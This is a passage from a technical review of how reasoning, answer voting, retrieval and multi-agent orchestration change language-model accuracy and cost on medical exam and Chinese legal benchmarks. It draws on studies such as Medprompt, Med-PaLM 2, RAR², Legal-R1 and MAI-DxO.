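| Task | Does the collection contain the answer? | Does the wording lead to it? | Does the model already know it? | Change with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exams | Usually the facts needed | Often not, if the case doesn't name the disease | Mostly, for strong models | Small, and negative for several strong models |
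| Findings of one medical paper | Yes | Yes | Rarely | +31 points for both GPT models |
| Chinese business regulations | Yes, by design | In most cases | Less than half the time | +7 to +18 points |
| German legal opinions | Most provisions, but not the doctrine | Rarely | In part | At most +4.1 points |
| Korean judgments | Yes, the cited authorities | Rarely | In part | +0.1 to +0.4 out of 10 |

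Retrieval produces large gains when the collection contains the answer, the question resembles the relevant passage, and the model hasn't learned the answer in training. Medical exams don't meet the last two conditions, since strong models have learned most of the material and the searches in the Yale study mostly returned irrelevant passages. Legal questions on recent rulings or obscure regulations should be better suited to retrieval, like the few Colombian questions that nearly every model got wrong without it.

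These conditions don't explain everything. The German models gained only 2 to 6 points even when the researchers gave them nearly all of the provisions they needed. Those provisions supplied rules but not the conclusion, and the same is true of many medical passages. A model given a page on ehrlichiosis still has to work out that the child in the question has it. A better search would therefore close only part of the gap on exam questions that describe a patient. Researchers could measure that part as Zubaer and colleagues did, by giving models the ideal passages for each question and counting the questions they still get wrong.

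## What is gained by combining reasoning, voting and retrieval?

Combining techniques usually improves accuracy more than using any one of them alone, but by less than the sum of their separate gains, because they often correct the same wrong answers. The extra gain also shrinks as models improve. The best-known combinations are from 2023, when Microsoft and Google used them to set records on the US medical licensing questions in MedQA.

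### Medprompt and Med-PaLM 2

Medprompt is Microsoft's method for prompting GPT-4, which was OpenAI's leading model at the time. Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023) designed it in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* to test whether prompting alone could make a general model outperform one trained for medicine. In a preparation stage, a program computes a vector for each of MedQA's training questions, and GPT-4 writes a chain of thought and an answer for each. The program keeps only the chains that end in the right answer.

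When a new question arrives, the program finds the five stored questions with the most similar vectors and puts them in the prompt, each with its chain of thought and answer. GPT-4 then answers the new question five times, with the options in a different order each time, and the program takes the most common answer. The search finds worked examples instead of documents, so the method needs a set of questions with known answers.

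Medprompt scored 90.2% on MedQA, where GPT-4 with five fixed examples and no chains of thought had scored 81.4%. Nori and colleagues added Medprompt's parts one at a time and measured each gain. The chains of thought added 3.4 points, and the examples and the shuffled vote added 2.2 points each. They warn that these gains depend on the order in which they added the parts.

Retrieving similar examples seems to have helped least. With fixed examples, chains of thought it wrote itself and no vote, GPT-4 scored 86.9%. The full method scored 3.3 points higher. If the vote accounts for 2.2 of those points, choosing similar examples added only about one. GPT-4's own chains worked better than those written by clinicians, which scored 83.8%. Using 20 examples and 11 votes raised the full method's score by 0.4 points.

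The gains extended beyond medicine and beyond the questions used in development. Medprompt improved on zero-shot prompting by an average of 7.3 points on eight other exam sets, including law and accounting. It also did slightly better on the 20% of each medical set that the researchers had held back until the end than on the rest.

Google's Med-PaLM 2 combined extra training on medical questions with a different way of merging samples, which Singhal, Tu and colleagues (2023) call ensemble refinement in *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models*. The model first samples 11 chains of thought. It is then given the question and all 11 chains, and generates a new explanation and answer. It runs this second step 33 times and returns the most common answer, which makes 44 calls per question. Since the model has the arguments as input, it can in principle adopt a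 minority answer with a better argument, which a simple vote can't do.

| Test | Five examples, no reasoning | Reasoning and a vote of 11 | Ensemble refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 79.7% | 83.7% | 85.4% |
| MedMCQA | 71.3% | 71.5% | 72.3% |
| PubMedQA | 79.2% | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| MMLU professional medicine | 95.2% | 93.4% | 92.3% |
| MMLU anatomy | 77.8% | 80.0% | 84.4% |

On MedQA, refinement scored 1.7 points higher than the vote and used four times as many calls. Singhal and colleagues did not test a plain vote over 44 samples, but voting usually improves accuracy little after the first ten or so samples, so extra sampling probably does not explain the whole difference.

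On PubMedQA, where the prompt includes the abstract, combining reasoning and voting lowered accuracy by 5 points. After the researchers tried other prompts on separate questions, a single run scored 79.8% and a vote over 11 runs scored 81.8%. The original loss therefore came largely from the prompt, and voting still added 2 points.

### The same methods on a reasoning model

A year later, Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024), in *From Medprompt to o1*, tested whether Medprompt's parts still helped o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason. With a plain prompt, o1-preview scored 96.0% on MedQA, almost 6 points more than GPT-4 with Medprompt. It also scored higher, 98.2% to 92.7%, on 275 questions from a Japanese licensing exam held after its training data ended. GPT-4 with Medprompt scored higher on MMLU's clinical-knowledge questions (95.8% to 93.6%), but the difference was about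 six questions out of 265.

Worked examples no longer helped o1-preview. Including five in the prompt clearly lowered its accuracy on MedQA, and their average effect across all the tests was neutral or negative. A more detailed description of the task helped slightly. Voting over shuffled options improved accuracy on every test, though there was little room to improve on MedQA, where Nori and colleagues report 96.0% for the plain prompt and about 96% for a vote of five.

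Prompt wording could still change how much the model reasoned, as effort settings do today. One prompt claimed an emergency and asked for the quickest possible answer, while another told the model to take as much time as it needed. The second produced more reasoning tokens and higher accuracy.

### Searching with a draft

Neither Medprompt nor ensemble refinement searches medical literature. In systems that do, the model's reasoning can also guide the search. For example, a search for a baby's symptoms as described, "weak in upper body and arms" and "won't move legs", may miss infant botulism. Searching with the model's draft reasoning may find it if the draft names the disease.

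Singhal, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Toward expert-level medical question answering with large language models*, built such a procedure for Med-PaLM 2 and called it chain of retrieval. The model answers the question from memory, splits its answer into separate claims and writes search queries to check them. The system runs the queries on Google, and the model summarises each document it finds. The model then writes a new answer from the question and the summaries. The researchers left the first answer out of the final prompt because they found it important to stop the model from anchoring on it.

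The study tested the procedure on 20 questions that specialists had sent to a consultation service at Stanford. Specialists preferred Med-PaLM 2's answers to those of generalist doctors 65% of the time, but preferred other specialists' answers to the model's about 60% of the time. The study did not include the model's answers without search, so it can't show what retrieval contributed.

Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *RAR²*, isolated the effect of using a model's reasoning as a search query. They asked Qwen 2.5 7B to reason about what knowledge a medical question might require, searched with that reasoning, and gave the model the 32 best passages. The final prompt contained the question and the passages but not the reasoning, so the reasoning could help only through the search. Accuracy was 4.8 points higher on average than when they searched with the question itself, and the gains were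 larger on difficult sets such as Medbullets and GPQA. On most of the tests, searching with the question itself was no better than not searching.

Across six medical question sets, the model averaged 47.2% without retrieval and 46.5% with a standard medical retrieval system. A system that asked follow-up questions over several rounds reached 51.8%, and a single search with the draft reached 54.3%. Xu and colleagues then trained the model on about 12,000 pairs of better and worse outputs. They counted a draft as good only if the model reached the right answer both directly from the draft and from the passages retrieved with it. This training raised the average to 60.5%.

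Writing more drafts helped much less than training did. The researchers increased the number of drafts from one to eight, either by joining them into a single long query or by having the model repeatedly search, read the results and write a new draft. Accuracy generally rose with the number of drafts, but by no more than about 2 points on either MedQA or Medbullets. Medbullets has 308 questions, so 2 points there is about six answers. Neither method took a vote on the final answers, so the experiment doesn't show what voting would add to retrieval.

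When a search is based on the model's draft reasoning, mistakes in the draft affect what it retrieves. In Kim and colleagues' case of the child with ehrlichiosis, the draft favoured parvovirus B19, so the search returned several reliable texts about the wrong disease. A vote over repeated runs would help only if most of the other runs started from a better guess. Leaving the draft out of the final prompt, as in chain of retrieval, doesn't solve the problem, because the retrieved passages still reflect the draft's guess. An obvious safeguard is to search for two or more competing diagnoses.

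### Letting the model direct the search

In agentic retrieval, the model decides when to search, what to search for and when to stop, so it can revise its search after reading an unhelpful result. *Legal-R1* (Pang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind for Chinese law, built from three copies of Qwen3-8B. The first, called the Lawyer, decides whether to search for a statute, search for a precedent or stop, and writes the search queries. The second filters and summarises the results, and the third writes the answer. The researchers trained only the Lawyer.

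One question is whether a court will automatically blacklist a debtor who misses a 25-day deadline. The system first looks up the criteria for blacklisting and finds that they depend on the debtor's ability to pay. It then looks up how ability to pay is defined, what the exemptions are, and finally a case in which a court applied the rules. It concludes that blacklisting isn't automatic. A single search could have missed the later provisions, because the question doesn't mention ability to pay.

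Pang and colleagues tested the system on two sets of legal tasks, LawBench and LexEval. The average in the last column combines each benchmark's own score with a grade from a language model.

| System | LawBench's own score | LexEval's own score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B alone | 24.7 | 18.0 | 27.85 |
| With training, no retrieval | 26.2 | 55.5 | 45.88 |
| With retrieval, no training | 52.0 | 50.5 | 55.91 |
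| Legal-R1 (both) | 57.4 | 56.5 | 60.28 |

Retrieval doubled the small model's average score, and the trained search added another 4.4 points. On LawBench, the trained search used about twice as many tokens per question as retrieval without training (10,862 versus 5,197).

On LexEval, the trained model scored almost as well without retrieval as with it. Either training or retrieval alone raised the score from 18 to over 50, possibly because both taught the model to answer in the expected form. On LawBench, by contrast, training without retrieval had almost no effect.

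Retrieval has an obvious advantage on the 500 LawBench questions that ask for the text of a particular provision. Without it, the trained model recited an outdated version of one article of the consumer protection law, and in another case gave the text of Article 32 instead of Article 36. Retrieval with reranking improved scores on 364 of the 500 questions.

However, retrieved law may not explain the whole LawBench gain. The untrained system averaged only 0.35 rounds of retrieval or reasoning per question. If that figure counts every search, the system searched on at most 35% of the questions, and those questions would have had to gain an average of 78 points out of 100 to produce the overall rise. The figure may leave out an automatic first search, but if it doesn't, much of the gain must come from other differences between the two set-ups, such as the prompts.

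Better evidence supports letting the model choose how often to search. Legal-R1 averaged 2.33 search rounds on LawBench and scored 57.4 on the benchmark's own measure. Versions that always searched once or three times scored 54.0 and 54.7, although they also used different prompts. Most of the training benefit came from imitating example searches, which raised the average score from 54.67 to 59.98. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good searches and answers, added only 0.3 points.

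### What a panel of simulated doctors adds

Diagnosis also involves deciding what to find out about the patient. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model starts with two or three sentences about a patient and has to ask questions or order tests. A second model with access to the full case file supplies the results, inventing plausible ones for tests the original doctors never ran.

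Microsoft's MAI-DxO is an orchestrator, a program that organises many calls to a model. It has one model play five doctors. The first ranks the three likeliest diagnoses, the second chooses tests that would tell them apart, and the third argues against the current favourite. The fourth objects to expensive tests that would add little, and the fifth checks the panel's work for consistency. These are the results with OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model:

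| System | Correct diagnoses | Cost of tests and visits per case |
|---|---|---|
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels | 85.5% | $7,184 |

A single panel raised o3's accuracy by 3.3 points, or ten cases, which could be chance. It clearly cut the cost of tests, by 40%. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. On its own, o3 fixed on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. The panel considered poisons available in the hospital from the start, asked about hand sanitiser, and confirmed the diagnosis for $795. Requiring the model to consider alternatives may therefore help keep it from sticking with a wrong first guess, though one case isn't enough to tell how often.

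The best result came from running several panels separately and having another panel choose among their diagnoses. This beat o3 alone by 6.9 points, more than chance would explain. But Nori and colleagues did not run o3 alone several times and choose among its answers in the same way, so the gain could come mostly from repeated attempts, with the five roles adding little.

Orchestration raised accuracy by an average of 11 points across models from several companies, and weaker models gained the most. The comparison prompt was very short, with instructions to order tests and ask questions but not to reason first. For models not trained to reason, an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt might have produced some of the same gain. None of the cases involved a healthy patient, so the study can't show how often the system would diagnose a disease that isn't there.

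### Do the gains add up?

Two techniques can correct quite different errors and still gain less together than the sum of their separate gains, because the second has fewer errors left to correct. Let e be the error rate with neither technique, and e₁ and e₂ the error rates with each one alone. If each technique corrects the same share of errors whether or not the other is present, the error rate with both is

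$$e_{\text{both}} = \frac{e_1 e_2}{e}$$

If two techniques each halve a 40% error rate, using both should leave 10%. A higher figure means that the errors they correct partly overlap.

RAR² and Legal-R1 both provide the numbers for this test. In RAR², Xu and colleagues trained their model to write better drafts, to make better use of the retrieved passages, or both. Training on drafts raised average accuracy from 54.3% to 58.0%, and training on the use of passages raised it to 58.9%. The formula predicts 62.2% for both together, and the result was 60.5%. For Legal-R1, if the points missing from a perfect score are treated as errors, the formula predicts a score of about 67 for training and retrieval together, but the system scored 60.3. These figures suggest that the benefits of its components overlap considerably, although Pang and colleagues describe them as "orthogonal", meaning independent.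 The calculation is rough, since a legal score out of 100 isn't a count of right answers.

Some combinations lower accuracy. Worked examples helped GPT-4 but made o1-preview less accurate on MedQA, and Kim and colleagues found that ordinary retrieval made GPT-5.4 less accurate. Each technique helped models that lacked what it supplied but distracted models that already had it.

Reasoning and retrieval can also strengthen each other. In Zhao, Hooi and Ng's test of GPT-5 mini on obscure facts, more reasoning raised accuracy only when the model had a search tool, presumably because it used the extra reasoning to work out what to look up next. The same should hold for expert questions that depend on several documents, as the question about the blacklisted debtor suggests.

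### What the same money buys

A technique that multiplies the number of model calls should be compared with paying for a better model. In the o1-preview study, Nori and colleagues calculated the cost of answering all 1,273 MedQA questions. GPT-4o reached about 88% with worked examples for $5, and 92% with Medprompt for $50. A vote over five o1-preview answers reached 96% for $500. A plain run of o1-preview was more accurate than Medprompt's combination of techniques on the older GPT-4 Turbo, and it cost less.

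Prices have fallen sharply since then. At the rate Freyer and colleagues report for GPT-6 Luna at low effort, the same 1,273 questions would cost about 10 cents, about one five-hundredth of what they cost using GPT-4o with Medprompt. Accuracy would also be higher, at 94.2%.

In law, GPT-5.4-Mini averaged 56.87 without retrieval, using about 400 tokens per LawBench question. Legal-R1 averaged 60.28 but used 27 times as many tokens. The difference in cost is smaller, because a token from an 8-billion-parameter model normally costs less to produce. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview, a much larger open model, scored 66.47 without retrieval. It also graded the answers and may have favoured its own, but it led on the benchmarks' own scores as well. Pang and colleagues did not give GPT-5.4-Mini or DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview a search tool, so their results can't show whether a stronger model with retrieval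 would do better. Trained search is therefore most clearly useful to an organisation that has to run a small model on its own computers.

Extra model calls are easier to justify when the answers lead to expensive actions. Running the model for MAI-DxO cost about 15 cents per case, while the tests it ordered cost thousands of dollars, so dozens of extra calls would save money if they avoided one unnecessary scan. Using several panels cost slightly less in tests than using o3 alone and led to 21 more correct diagnoses across the 304 cases.
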